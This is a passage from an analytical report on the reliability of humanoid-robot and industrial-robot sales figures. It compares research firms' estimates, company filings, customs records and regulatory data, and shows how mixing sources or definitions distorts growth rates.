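| Counterpoint | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,800 | 22,500 |
| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 | 25,000 |

Counterpoint's and IDC's totals are close because large differences cancel out. IDC counts fewer robots from each of the two leading makers and about twice as many from everyone else. It may include more small makers, or more of the cheap consumer models. The two leaders hold about 74% of the market in Counterpoint's data and about 54% in IDC's, so a forecaster's view of how concentrated the industry is would depend on which source they used.

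The same arithmetic casts doubt on the committee's figure of 40,000. Even with Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot and Unitree, the highest of the three, more than 23,000 robots would have to come from other Chinese makers. Counterpoint Research (2026) credits the third, fourth and fifth largest makers with about 2,750 in total, including 650 from Leju, the fifth. The other 20,500 or so would require at least 32 more companies of Leju's size. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, so this is possible, but it seems more likely that the committee used a broader definition or counted robots at an earlier stage, such as production. The alliance's figure of 30,000 would require about 17 more companies of Leju's size, which is more plausible but still far from the research firms' counts.

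### China's share

Reports on the first half of 2026 put China's share of the humanoid market at 97%, 95% or 77.9%, depending on the source and on whether the share is for Chinese makers or Chinese customers. IDC found that 95% of the robots came from Chinese makers and 77.9% went to Chinese customers. In SAG's data, the shares were more than 97% and more than 85%. Counterpoint's figure for 2025, more than 80%, is the share of robots installed in China.

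The committee's 97% is almost certainly the share of humanoids made by Chinese companies. With its count of 40,000, that leaves about 1,200 made by companies elsewhere. IDC's 5% share for non-Chinese makers comes to about 1,250, so the two sources nearly agree on foreign production and differ almost entirely on the number of robots made by Chinese companies.

Chan reports that Barclays put the share of Chinese humanoids at around 85% for 2025, but IDC put Chinese makers' share at 95% for the same year. Barclays may have used a narrower definition, or its figure may refer to customers rather than makers.

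The gap between Chinese makers' share of supply and Chinese customers' share of purchases also gives a minimum for Chinese exports. In IDC's data, Chinese makers supplied at least 4,300 more humanoids than Chinese customers bought, and the surplus must have gone abroad. SAG's shares imply a surplus of only about 2,300. Trade records could in principle show which figure is closer to actual exports.

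Some published shares mix the two measures. 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026), an article largely about AgiBot's achievements, cites IDC in giving the company 35% of the world market and more than 45% of the Chinese market. AgiBot's worldwide shipments of about 8,600 are 45% of the 19,000 robots that Chinese customers bought. The Chinese share can therefore be right only if AgiBot exported almost nothing. Otherwise, someone has divided its worldwide shipments by Chinese purchases.

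### False growth from mixed sources

A forecaster who takes last year's total from one source and this year's from another can get very different growth rates depending on the sources. Doubling the committee's 40,000 gives a yearly rate of 80,000, which is about 6 times Omdia's 13,000 for 2025 and suggests 6-fold growth a year. Doubling SAG's half-year figure and dividing by IDC's 18,000 gives only 2.1-fold. Comparing each firm's count with its own earlier count gives about 2.8-fold for both Counterpoint and IDC. Over three years, growth of 2.1-fold a year multiplies the market by about 9, 2.8-fold by 22, and 6-fold by more than 200.

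Doubling a half-year figure usually gives too low an annual total in a growing market, because the second half is usually larger. Counterpoint's own forecast of more than 50,000 for 2026 implies 3.1-fold growth. After the third quarter that forecast looks low, since reaching 50,000 would take only about 12,000 more robots in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third.

Using one source removes the false growth but doesn't establish the true growth rate. Counterpoint reported growth of nearly 300% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while IDC reported 432%. Both firms agree on the 2.8-fold ratio, so their growth figures must differ because they divide 2025 differently between its two halves.

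| | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 22,500 | 25,000 |
| Stated growth on first half of 2025 | just under 4-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Implied first half of 2025 | 5,700 | 4,700 |
| Whole of 2025 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| Implied second half of 2025 | 10,300 | 13,300 |
| Growth from second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold |

Counterpoint places about 36% of 2025's robots in the first half of the year, and IDC places about 26% there. Their estimates for early 2025 differ by 1,000 robots, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between their growth rates. The 2,500-robot difference between their estimates for 2026 accounts for the rest. In a market this small, the growth rate depends heavily on the base, which few people were measuring carefully at the time.

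If growth is measured from the second half of 2025 instead, the market grows faster in Counterpoint's figures than in IDC's. It grows 2.2-fold in six months against 1.9-fold, or about 4.8-fold against 3.5-fold annualized. A forecaster could therefore cite either firm as the more optimistic one, depending on the starting period.

The "installations" label on Counterpoint's 2025 count can't explain the difference, because a true count of installations should have put fewer robots in the first half of the year, not more. The smaller makers are a better explanation. IDC counts many more of their robots, and if most of these companies had barely started selling in early 2025, including them would add little to the base period and a lot to later ones. A revision to IDC's 2025 data could also have contributed, and IDC's prices are weak evidence that there was one.

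Growth during 2025 is even less certain. IDC reported an increase of 508%, which implies that makers worldwide shipped about 3,000 humanoids in 2024. But Unitree's prospectus implies that the company shipped at most about 130 in 2023 and 2024 combined. Either other companies shipped nearly all of the 3,000, or IDC's 2024 count was too high and the market grew faster in 2025 than IDC reported.

Counterpoint's newest data suggest that growth is slowing. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the second half would total about 32,000 robots, roughly 3.1 times the implied figure for the second half of 2025. That would be clearly below the nearly 4-fold growth in the first half, though a strong fourth quarter could close much of the gap.

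Reporters also introduce errors. SAG's count rose from 5,100 to 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The later count is 3.7 times the earlier one, but Cheng described the increase as "nearly tripling". It is safest to calculate growth from two counts by the same firm, after checking that the firm hasn't revised the earlier one.

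### How much agreement between trackers proves

Omdia's and Counterpoint's estimates of Unitree's 2025 sales differed by only about 3%, but both were more than 20% below the company's figure. Someone who judged the uncertainty by the gap between the two estimates would have been far too confident. The firms probably made similar errors because they lacked the same information.

Omdia, Counterpoint and IDC also published similar estimates for AgiBot, probably because AgiBot had already published a number. It announced its 5,000th robot late in 2025, and soon afterwards all three firms put its sales for the year between 5,100 and 5,200. Counterpoint's release mentions the 5,000 robots in the same sentence as AgiBot's market share. But the 5,000 included every robot AgiBot had ever built. Any robots built in earlier years or not yet sold should have made the firms' estimates of 2025 sales lower.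 The firms may have had better private information from AgiBot, but their estimates would also be this close if each had started from the announcement.

Makers also have a reason to help the firms that rank them, because they can use a high rank for publicity. AgiBot did this with IDC's results in RoboticsTomorrow's *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios* (2026), which describes the 5,200 robots that IDC counted as shipped as "delivered". This doesn't mean that AgiBot misled IDC, but a research firm that relies on makers' answers is asking companies that benefit from a high rank, and asking the same companies three times doesn't reduce the bias.

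The 2026 rankings are a weaker case of the same problem. Counterpoint and SAG list the same five makers in the same order, and both give Unitree exactly 31%, according to a comparison published by Counterpoint Research. Their totals differ by 18%, so neither simply copied the other. The shares may match because both firms are right about how the market is divided, or because both got similar information from the same companies. IDC, however, gives Unitree about 20%. The firms also disagree about customers. SAG assigns more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, while IDC assigns 69% to research, performances and government data centres.

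Agreement would mean more if one of the counts came from people other than the makers. In January 2026, three days before Unitree's own statement, TMTPost's *Unitree Robotics Ships Over 5,500 Humanoid Robots in 2025* (2026) gave the correct total and attributed it to Unitree's distributors and suppliers. These companies may have heard the number from Unitree, but they also handle the robots and parts, so they could have noticed if it was a thousand too high.

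## What robot makers say about their own sales

Trackers and federations get much of their data from robot makers, which also publish their own figures in press releases, interviews and stock-exchange filings. A maker that wants to look bigger can usually do so with a true figure, by publishing a count of something other than robots sold and letting readers mistake it for sales.

### True figures that mislead

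AgiBot had produced 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The company told the newspaper that its figures proved it could build robots on a large scale and "deploy them effectively", but a production total can't prove effective deployment. Trackers credit AgiBot with about 5,200 humanoids in 2025 and between 8,400 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026, so it had probably shipped no more than about 15,000 by the end of June. It may have shipped many of the rest over the summer, but none of these numbers measures how many robots are in use.

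AgiBot (2026) put its shipments for the first half of 2026 at about 9,700, citing an estimate by Counterpoint, although the company must know the true number. Counterpoint's estimate was the highest of the three trackers'. A company that quotes a tracker can get a favourable number into the news without vouching for it.

Lifetime totals are easy to mistake for recent sales. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), Unitree announced on 12 August 2026 that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids to date. Three weeks later, Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* reported that Unitree had delivered 18,000 in the first seven months of the year. Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and had sold over 400 before that, so it can have built only about 11,000 in 2026 by 12 August.

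The mistake would roughly double the growth estimate. Annualizing 18,000 deliveries in seven months and comparing the result with Unitree's 5,500 shipments in 2025 suggests 5.6-fold growth, while comparing production with production gives about 2.8-fold.

A broad definition of "humanoid" can inflate a sales total even more. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, but Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) also gave a total of 16,123 for all its humanoids. The other 15,202 are smaller robots such as AI Wukong, a consumer companion, and Yanshee, a desktop robot for teaching programming. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* puts revenue from these smaller robots at 32.7 million yuan, or about 2,150 yuan (roughly $300) each, compared with about 641,000 yuan for each full-size robot. The smaller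 robots made up 94% of the humanoids UBTECH sold and 5% of its humanoid revenue.

UBTECH sold 12,759 of these robots and 1,079 full-size ones in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The total of 13,838 is larger than Omdia's count for the whole world that year, so Omdia can't have included all of them.

UBTECH's 15,202 teaching and companion robots might explain the Chinese industry committee's surprisingly high count of 40,000 for the first half of 2026. IDC's data imply that Chinese makers shipped nearly 24,000 humanoids in that period, and adding UBTECH's robots gives about 39,000. This is only a guess, because the committee hasn't published its definition.

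UBTECH's claim to lead the world also depends on how "full-size" is defined. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) describes the company as first in 2025, by both units and revenue, among humanoids over 160 cm tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. IDC credited AgiBot with 1,300 full-size robots, more than UBTECH's 1,079, possibly because IDC's height threshold is lower, at 150 cm.

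### Orders, capacity and a production target

UBTECH's published figures come from several stages between a plan and a sale.

| UBTECH's figure | Number |
|---|---|
| Orders for the U1 companion robot, by 1 September 2026 | over 13,361 |
| Production target for 2026 | 10,000 |
| Yearly production capacity at the end of 2025 | over 6,000 |
| Full-size humanoids sold in 2025 | 1,079 |
| Full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 | 921 |

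Orders for the U1, a lifelike robot that UBTECH introduced in June 2026, are already more than 14 times the company's full-size robot sales in the first half of the year. An order count alone doesn't show how many buyers have paid a deposit or can still cancel. Production capacity is also a poor guide to sales. In 2025, UBTECH sold fewer than a fifth as many full-size robots as its factories could build per year by December, though it may have added much of that capacity late in the year.

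It is not yet known whether UBTECH will meet its target of 10,000 robots. The target appears to cover only full-size models, because UBTECH repeated it in a passage about them in its interim results, and sales of teaching and companion models had already passed 15,000 by June. First-half sales of full-size robots were 9% of the target. Production may have been higher, but at the capacity UBTECH reported for December, it would have built only about 3,000 robots in six months. It would then have to build 7,000 in the second half, more than twice as many.

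If UBTECH sells as many full-size humanoids in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will sell about 1,840 that year, or 18% of the number it planned to build. Even if sales then doubled every year, they would take almost two and a half more years to reach 10,000.

If a company publishes no sales figures, its total for a year is uncertain even after the year ends. Robotics and Automation News listed Omdia's market shares for 2025, which imply about 260 humanoids for Figure and about 130 each for Tesla and Agility Robotics, all American companies. Omdia rounded the shares to whole percentages, so the numbers for Tesla and Agility could be off by half. Counterpoint's figure for Tesla was almost 800, about six times the number implied by Omdia's share. The fraction of its 2025 plan that Tesla achieved is therefore also about six times as high by Counterpoint's count as by Omdia's.

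### UBTECH's factory robots

In its results for 2025, UBTECH announced the "official transition" of humanoids "from field trial to commercial application". The company wrote that its main factory model, Walker S2, was becoming able to take over jobs from people, including moving boxes, sorting parts and inspecting products.

IDC's customer breakdown and the small pilots IFR described at carmakers suggest that the industry as a whole is at a much earlier stage, though UBTECH could be an exception.

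UBTECH is more cautious in its interim results than in its annual ones. It describes "solution validation" for tasks such as handling materials, loading sheet metal and sorting parcels, which sounds more like testing than routine production. For loading and unloading with its newest AI models, UBTECH reported a 75% success rate in the laboratory. At that rate, a robot that made one attempt a minute would fail 120 times in an eight-hour shift, so a person would have to stay close by. The success rate may be higher for simpler jobs, and UBTECH may use older, more reliable methods in factories. The number of robots at a customer's site, their working hours and how often people had to step in would be much better evidence than either description.

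In a passage about wheeled humanoids for logistics, UBTECH listed Foxconn, Honda, Jabil and OPmobility among the companies to which it had delivered projects. Yet its accounts for the same six months show no revenue from full-size humanoids in logistics. UBTECH may have recorded those sales under another heading, or the projects may have consisted mainly of warehouse vehicles, which are also part of its logistics business. Either way, the list doesn't show how many humanoids each company bought or whether any of them has gone beyond a trial.

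Sales counts also don't show how much of the robots' work people do by remote control. UBTECH's full-size category excludes remote-controlled robots, but its interim results describe remote operation as one of several methods the company combines for industrial tasks. UBTECH has also tested controlling robots from another region and set up regular test stations for this at a data centre.

Some of the demand comes from data-collection centres, which UBTECH named as one of four main fields for its orders in 2025. UBTECH put about 96% of its full-size humanoid revenue for the first half of 2026 in a broad category for "other" sectors, which doesn't separate factories from data-collection centres.

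A government-funded centre is a real customer, but its purchases depend on public budgets and on the need for training data. It may stop buying once it has enough robots, whereas a factory whose robots save money has a reason to buy more. A forecaster who treats the two kinds of sale alike may therefore overestimate how long growth will last.

Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reported in October that Unitree's robots were used mainly for commercial performances and research, and hadn't yet entered production work on a large scale.

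### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to stay quiet

Share prices give makers a strong reason to show growth. Unitree sold about a tenth of its shares for 6.1 billion yuan in August 2026, which valued the company at around 61 billion yuan. That was about 36 times its 2025 revenue, which China Daily put at 1.70 billion yuan. According to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*, the shares rose from an offer price of 150.80 yuan to a peak of 1,100, and still traded at 666 in late October. At 666 yuan, the company was worth nearly 160 times its 2025 revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to multiply.

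Unitree announced its 18,000th humanoid one week before its shares began trading. The timing helps explain why Unitree publicized a lifetime total, but it doesn't make the figure suspect, because companies often publish good news around a listing.

Private companies face similar pressure when they raise money. Figure reached a valuation of $39 billion in September 2025, according to Caixin Global. Omdia estimates that it shipped about 260 robots that year, which puts its valuation at about $150 million per robot shipped.

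Governments add to the pressure. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* cites a CNBC report that Beijing has directed local governments to give robot start-ups subsidized land and offices, and has ordered banks to lend to them on favourable terms. Officials find it easier to support a company with high sales, and they can present its success as their own. The planning agency that publicized UBTECH's first place is part of the government of Shenzhen, UBTECH's home city.

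Chinese planners warned in November 2025 that the humanoid sector was becoming crowded. Chinese makers had launched over 330 models by the end of that year, according to official figures in the same Global Times article. In a crowded field, a high ranking can reassure customers that a supplier will still be around to repair its robots.

Outright fraud has a precedent in China's electric-vehicle industry. In 2016, the finance ministry found that several bus makers had claimed subsidies for electric vehicles they hadn't finished building. Those makers received money for each vehicle, whereas the support that CNBC described for robot makers consists of land, offices and loans, which don't depend directly on the number of robots sold. Faking robot sales is therefore less profitable, but it may be harder to detect because humanoids, unlike buses, don't need licence plates. UBTECH's and Unitree's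 figures include misleading comparisons but show no sign of made-up robots.

Robot makers also have reasons to withhold sales figures. Competitors can learn from them, and a company preparing to list its shares risks legal trouble if it publishes a number that its accounts later contradict. Unitree said nothing about its 2025 sales until January 2026, so the trackers had to guess, and their estimates were too low.

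### What company accounts add

Unitree's prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), contains three years of audited accounts and a table of humanoid sales for each year. The figures below come from the prospectus, with the cost per robot calculated from Unitree's total production costs.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Revenue (million yuan) | Average price (yuan) | Cost per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 3.0 | 593,400 | 73,000 |
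| 2024 | 412 | 107.3 | 260,400 | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 867.8 | 166,400 | 61,000 |

Unitree recorded 5,215 sales for 2025, about 5% below its shipments of 5,500 and 20% below its production of 6,500. A gap between shipments and sales is normal, because a company records revenue when the customer takes control of the product, which can be after the robot leaves the factory. The prospectus mentions that some customers inspect and accept their purchases late in the year.

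The unsold robots don't seem to be evidence of a hidden failure. Unitree's accounts imply that it held parts and products worth about 370 million yuan at the end of 2025. At 61,000 yuan each, the 1,285 robots produced but not sold would make up about a fifth of that value.

Mixing these stages can produce large errors. The yearly table shows that Unitree sold 417 humanoids in 2023 and 2024 combined. Subtracting the 5,500 it shipped in 2025 from the 5,632 it sold from 2023 to 2025 would give at most about 130. The estimate is so far off because sales and shipments in 2025 differed by 5%, which is a large number of robots compared with total sales in the two earlier years. Unitree's 412 sales in 2024 were about 14% of the 3,000 humanoids that IDC's growth rate implies for the world that year.

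The table also shows that Unitree's humanoid unit sales rose 12.7-fold in 2025, while its humanoid revenue rose only 8.1-fold because the average price fell by 36%. The company attributes the fall to price cuts and to the G1, a mid-sized model that costs less than its first full-size robot. The average robot still sold for 2.7 times its production cost, so Unitree has room to cut prices further.

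UBTECH's filings give yearly totals and growth rates, from which it is possible to work out each half-year.

| Period | Full-size humanoids sold | Revenue (million yuan) | Revenue per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 3 | 35.6 | 11.9 million |
| First half of 2025 | 45 | 38.2 | 849,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,034 | 782.4 | 757,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 921 | 590.3 | 641,000 |

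UBTECH correctly reported that its sales of full-size robots grew by 1,946.7% in the first half of 2026, from 45 a year earlier to 921. Compared with the second half of 2025, unit sales fell by 11% and revenue by 25%.

The pause in growth may be partly seasonal. Unitree made 41% of its 2024 revenue and 31% of its 2025 revenue in the last quarter, and said that some customers buy on annual budgets. UBTECH sells to similar customers. Even so, a forecaster who extended the 20-fold yearly growth would miss that sales had stopped rising, at least temporarily.

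Accounts also contain evidence about whether customers pay. In 2025, Unitree's customers owed it an average of about nine days' worth of sales, which suggests real buyers who pay promptly or in advance. UBTECH recorded a credit impairment loss of 91 million yuan in the first half of 2026, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. Companies record such losses when they doubt that customers will pay everything they owe. The loss covers all of UBTECH's businesses, so the doubtful debts may have nothing to do with humanoids, but the loss equals 7% of the company's revenue for the period.

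An auditor's opinion covers a company's financial statements, but the number of robots sold doesn't necessarily get the same scrutiny as the revenue. UBTECH's interim results are not audited at all. Still, filings are usually more reliable than news reports about them. For example, Yicai Global reported that UBTECH's first-half loss had widened by 23%, but UBTECH's accounts show that it narrowed by 23%, from 440 million to 339 million yuan.

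### Checking unit sales against revenue

Revenue makes it possible to test a sales claim even when a company doesn't publish a full breakdown:

units sold = total revenue × share from humanoids ÷ average price

The share and the price usually aren't known exactly, but a plausible range for each gives a range for sales. Yicai Global's report of 18,000 deliveries in seven months is a good test. Unitree's revenue was about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard, and 665 million in the third quarter. Counting a third of the third-quarter revenue as July's gives about 1.37 billion yuan for the seven months.

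In 2025, humanoids brought in 52% of Unitree's revenue from its main business, and most of the rest came from four-legged robots. If that share held, 18,000 deliveries would mean an average price of about 39,500 yuan. That is less than a quarter of the 2025 average and well below the 61,000 yuan that each robot cost to make that year. Unitree was profitable in the first half of 2026, so it is very unlikely to have sold that many robots at that price. Anyone with the revenue figures could have spotted the mistake without knowing about the production announcement.

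The same method gives a less certain result for Unitree's actual sales in the first half of 2026. The basic version of the G1 starts at 85,000 yuan, so the average price could be 80,000 only if a large share of the robots sold were cheaper models.

| Humanoids' share of revenue | Units at 80,000 yuan | Units at 120,000 yuan | Units at 166,400 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
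| 70% | 10,100 | 6,700 | 4,800 |

The estimates from IDC (5,000), SAG (5,900) and Counterpoint (7,000) all fit within this range, so revenue can rule out extreme claims but can't show which tracker is right. Knowing the company's humanoid revenue for the period would narrow the range considerably, and knowing its average price too would be enough to identify the right estimate.

AgiBot's claims are consistent with its reported revenue, which was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and, according to its co-founder Peng Zhihui, close to 2 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of it came from humanoids, Omdia's estimate of 5,168 robots for 2025 and Counterpoint's of 9,700 for the first half of 2026 imply about 203,000 and 206,000 yuan per robot. Revenue and estimated shipments thus grew at almost the same rate. But IDC's lower estimate of 8,600 for that half-year implies about 233,000 yuan per robot,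 which is also believable. The revenue figures also come from AgiBot, so they aren't an independent check like Unitree's audited accounts.

Estimating unit sales by dividing revenue by price can fail badly when the revenue includes more than robots. UBTECH had 35.6 million yuan of full-size humanoid revenue in 2024 but sold only three full-size humanoids, which works out to almost 12 million yuan per robot. The category covers "products and services", so most of the money probably came from services or other work. Dividing the revenue by a later price of about 757,000 yuan would have suggested 47 robots instead of three.

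## Government records, customer surveys and observed use

Statistics offices, customs services, robot buyers and safety regulators all hold information about robots, and none of them gains from a high sales figure. Some of this information still comes from manufacturers, but the law requires them to report it and they don't choose which number to publish. None of these sources yet gives a full count of humanoids in use. Together they can expose some errors in the sellers' figures, and their data on driverless taxis are much better than their data on humanoids.

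### Twice as many robots made as installed

China's National Bureau of Statistics collects output figures from industrial companies every month except January. Its *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* put 2025 industrial robot output at 773,074, up 28%. IFR counted 354,000 installations in China that year. The two figures also differed widely in 2024. The bureau's growth rate implies output of about 604,000 that year. IFR counted 295,000 installations, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025).

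The bureau counts robots made in China, including those from foreign-owned factories. IFR counts robots installed in China, wherever they were made. One equation connects the two:

installations = production + imports − exports − growth in unsold stock

Exports used to account for very little of the gap. In IFR's *China's New Growth Strategy Backed by Robots*, a representative of the Chinese robot alliance said that less than 5% of robots went abroad. At that rate, exports in 2024 would be at most 30,000 robots, about a tenth of the gap.

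Exports have since grown quickly. According to Gasgoo's *China's Robot Exports Reach Nearly 20 Billion Yuan* (2026), China exported about 70,000 industrial robots in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 168,000 a year. Global Times reported that the value of these exports rose 42% in the first quarter. If the number of robots grew at the same pace, China exported roughly 118,000 in 2025, or 28% of that year's gap. Imports make the rest harder to explain, because they should raise installations without raising domestic production.

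Differing definitions and double counting may explain much of the remainder. The bureau may include simple handling machines that have too few axes to meet IFR's definition. It may also count the same robot arm twice, once when the manufacturer reports it and again when another company builds it into a welding station and reports the station as a robot. The bureau says it removes duplicates from corporate groups that operate in several regions, but that wouldn't catch two unrelated companies reporting the same machine.

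IFR's count could also be too low, because its survey may miss some Chinese makers. The bureau leaves out companies with less than 20 million yuan in yearly revenue, but that can't explain the gap, because including them would make its total even higher.

The revenue threshold also affects growth rates, because companies enter the survey when their revenue passes it. The bureau originally reported about 556,000 robots for 2024. Dividing the 2025 figure by that number gives growth of 39%, while the bureau's own rate, which adjusts for the change in coverage, is 28%. IFR's count of installations grew 20%. At these three rates, the market would double in 2.1, 2.8 or 3.8 years.

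The main advantage of the production data is speed. On 19 October 2026 the bureau announced that output in the first nine months of the year had risen 29.1%, according to CRI's *중국, 올해 1~3분기 산업용 로봇 생산량 전년 동기 대비 29.1% 증가* (2026). IFR had published its figures for 2025 less than four weeks earlier. The production data are also noisy. South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll out despite global decline* gives growth of 35.6% for the first half of 2025, and by December the monthly rate had fallen to 14.7%. A forecaster who expected that slowdown to last would have been wrong, because growth averaged 29.1% over the next nine months.

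The bureau's published table lists 18.6 million service robots for 2025 but has no separate line for humanoids. If the total includes them, IDC's 18,000 humanoids would be about 0.1% of it, and even a tenfold increase in their number would be hard to see.

China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to *Hi-Tech & Innovation* (2026), a newsletter from Italy's trade agency, ICE. The ministry promotes the industry, and Counterpoint counted only a little over 38,000 shipments worldwide in the first nine months. Gasgoo reported that the ministry also set a goal for its own campaign to train humanoids in real workplaces: deployment "at the scale of 10,000 units" by the end of 2026.

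### A customs line shared with robot dogs

On 1 January 2026 China introduced a separate tariff line, 8479.8970, for "intelligent bionic robots". Yicai's *China to Add New Robot Tariff Categories to Boost High-Tech Trade* reported that the new robot lines would help companies track trade more accurately. According to a summary by the law firm Global Law Office, published by CTILS, the legal definition covers robots that closely imitate the form and behaviour of humans or animals, including mammals, insects, birds and fish. Humanoids and four-legged robot dogs therefore fall under the same code.

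Customs officials announced in mid-July that exports under this heading had passed 10,000 in the first half of 2026 and had gone to more than 90 countries and regions, according to TechNode's *China's electric vehicle exports rise 68.7% in H1 2026* (2026). On the same day, Hüseynzadə's *China exported more than 10,000 humanoid robots in the first half* (2026) described all of them as humanoids.

In October, 钟 (2026) published a more detailed breakdown in *国产机器人，前8个月海外卖了350亿，广东独占鳌头*. Customs records for January to August showed exports of 14,458 bionic robots worth 1.168 billion yuan, an average of about 80,800 yuan ($12,000) each. Companies registered in Zhejiang province, where Unitree has its headquarters, accounted for 49% of the robots and 61% of the value. Unitree sells large numbers of both humanoids and robot dogs, so these figures don't show how many of each were exported.

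The average price gives a rough estimate of the humanoid share, but only with assumptions about what each type costs. Suppose exported robot dogs average 30,000 yuan. If humanoids average 150,000, 42% of the exports were humanoids, or about 6,100. If humanoids average 100,000, the share rises to 73%, or about 10,500.

These records can test the trackers only loosely. IDC's data imply that China exported at least 4,300 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and SAG's imply at least 2,300. Both figures are well below the customs total of 10,000 bionic robots. That total would contradict a claim that China had exported, say, 20,000 humanoids in that period, provided exporters used the right code. But customs records miss robots that stay in China, where most humanoids go by IDC's count. They also include robots that a maker sends to its own foreign branch without selling them.

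Importing countries can't easily check the Chinese figures. Countries share only the first six digits of a tariff code and choose the rest themselves. *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (US Customs and Border Protection, 2025) places four AgiBot robots, including a full-size humanoid 169 cm tall, under 8479.89.9599, a catch-all line for machines without a category of their own. American import totals therefore mix humanoids with unrelated equipment.

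The new Chinese lines have also created false growth. Cleaning robots, which also got their own lines in 2026, dominate the totals. Global Times' *China's robot exports near 20 billion yuan in Jan-May* (2026) reported exports of 10.377 million robots in five months, of which bionic robots made up less than 0.1%. 钟's figures allow a comparison of growth with and without the new lines.

| China's robot exports, January to August | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
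|---|---|---|---|
| All robot lines that existed each year | 7.8 billion yuan | 35.1 billion yuan | 4.5-fold |
| Only the ten lines in both years | 7.8 billion yuan | 9.2 billion yuan | 19% |

每经网's *前10月，深圳机器人出海同比增13.1倍* (2026) reported in December that Shenzhen's exports of separately listed robots had grown more than 13-fold in the first ten months of the year. It didn't mention the new customs lines, which probably explain most of the increase, since cleaning robots make up 84% of robot exports from Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. From 2027 onwards, both years in each comparison will include the new lines, so they should no longer inflate the growth figures.

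### Why few firms can own many robots

Customer surveys measure robot use without relying on sellers' figures. The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey asked firms about their use of five technologies, including robots, from 2016 to 2018. In *Automation and the Workforce*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from more than 300,000 firms. Only about 2% of firms used robots, but those firms employed about 16% of workers.

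Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, gathers similar data through national surveys of roughly 150,000 enterprises with at least ten employees. In 2018, 7% of them used industrial or service robots. The share was 25% among large enterprises and 5% among small ones. The overall share was still 7% in 2020.

The number of robots can rise sharply while the share of firms that own them stays almost flat. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 20 own ten robots each. A year later, those 20 firms have doubled their fleets and two more firms have bought five robots each. The number of robots has risen from 200 to 410, but the share of firms with robots has risen only from 2% to 2.2%. Most firms are small and have no use for a robot. Large firms are the most likely to own robots, and once they do, they can buy hundreds more without changing the share.

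The share of firms that use robots is a poor measure of how many robots there are, but it shows how widely they have spread. If unit sales rise for years while this share barely changes, growth depends on a small group of buyers and could stop when they have enough robots.

For forecasting, it is more useful to ask how many robots a site has. The Census Bureau asked American factories this in its manufacturing survey for 2018, along with questions about robots bought during the year and spending on them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) used the answers in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* and found that robots cluster heavily in certain regions. Because owners report both their stock of robots and their new purchases, forecasters don't have to estimate the stock by assuming a 12-year service life.

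The surveys' main weakness is delay. Researchers published the American results for 2018 in 2022 and 2023, and a market that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. Business surveys would also miss many current buyers of humanoids, including public universities, government data centres and, in Eurostat's case, rental companies with fewer than ten employees. Unless a questionnaire lists humanoids separately, a factory with one humanoid and 500 welding arms looks the same as a factory with only welding arms.

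### What regulators know about driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are also mobile robots, although IFR excludes them. American regulators know far more about them than about humanoids. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California's utilities commission collects regular reports on trips and miles from companies that carry passengers. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate, and the miles also show whether a company is using its vehicles.

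Recall notices also reveal fleet sizes. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has to tell NHTSA how many vehicles may be affected. A software fault usually affects every vehicle running that version, so the notice comes close to a count of the fleet. Waymo, the largest American operator, filed these recalls in 2024 and 2025:

| Recall | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 |
| June 2024 | 672 |
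| May 2025 | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 |

The number of vehicles in Waymo's recall notices doubled about every eight months from the first notice to the last. Waymo was legally required to report these numbers and had no reason to exaggerate the size of a recall.

Even data this good need careful dating. The May 2025 notice covered 1,212 vehicles running software that Waymo had replaced in November 2024. Someone who dated that count to May would conclude that the fleet had been doubling every 13 months since June 2024, when the correct date gives a doubling every six months.

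Makers of humanoids don't seem to face a comparable duty to report fleet sizes, hours of operation or the amount of human help. Under more general rules, American companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products, and employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work. These rules produce information only after something has gone wrong, and an injury count is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the robots worked.

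If makers gave every humanoid an identity code and registered it at the factory, the register would provide an official production count. It could show how many robots are in use only if owners also had to report sales, long periods of storage and scrapping. A voluntary register would have the same weakness as IFR's service robot survey, because totals would rise whenever another maker joined.

### Serial numbers, parts and job advertisements

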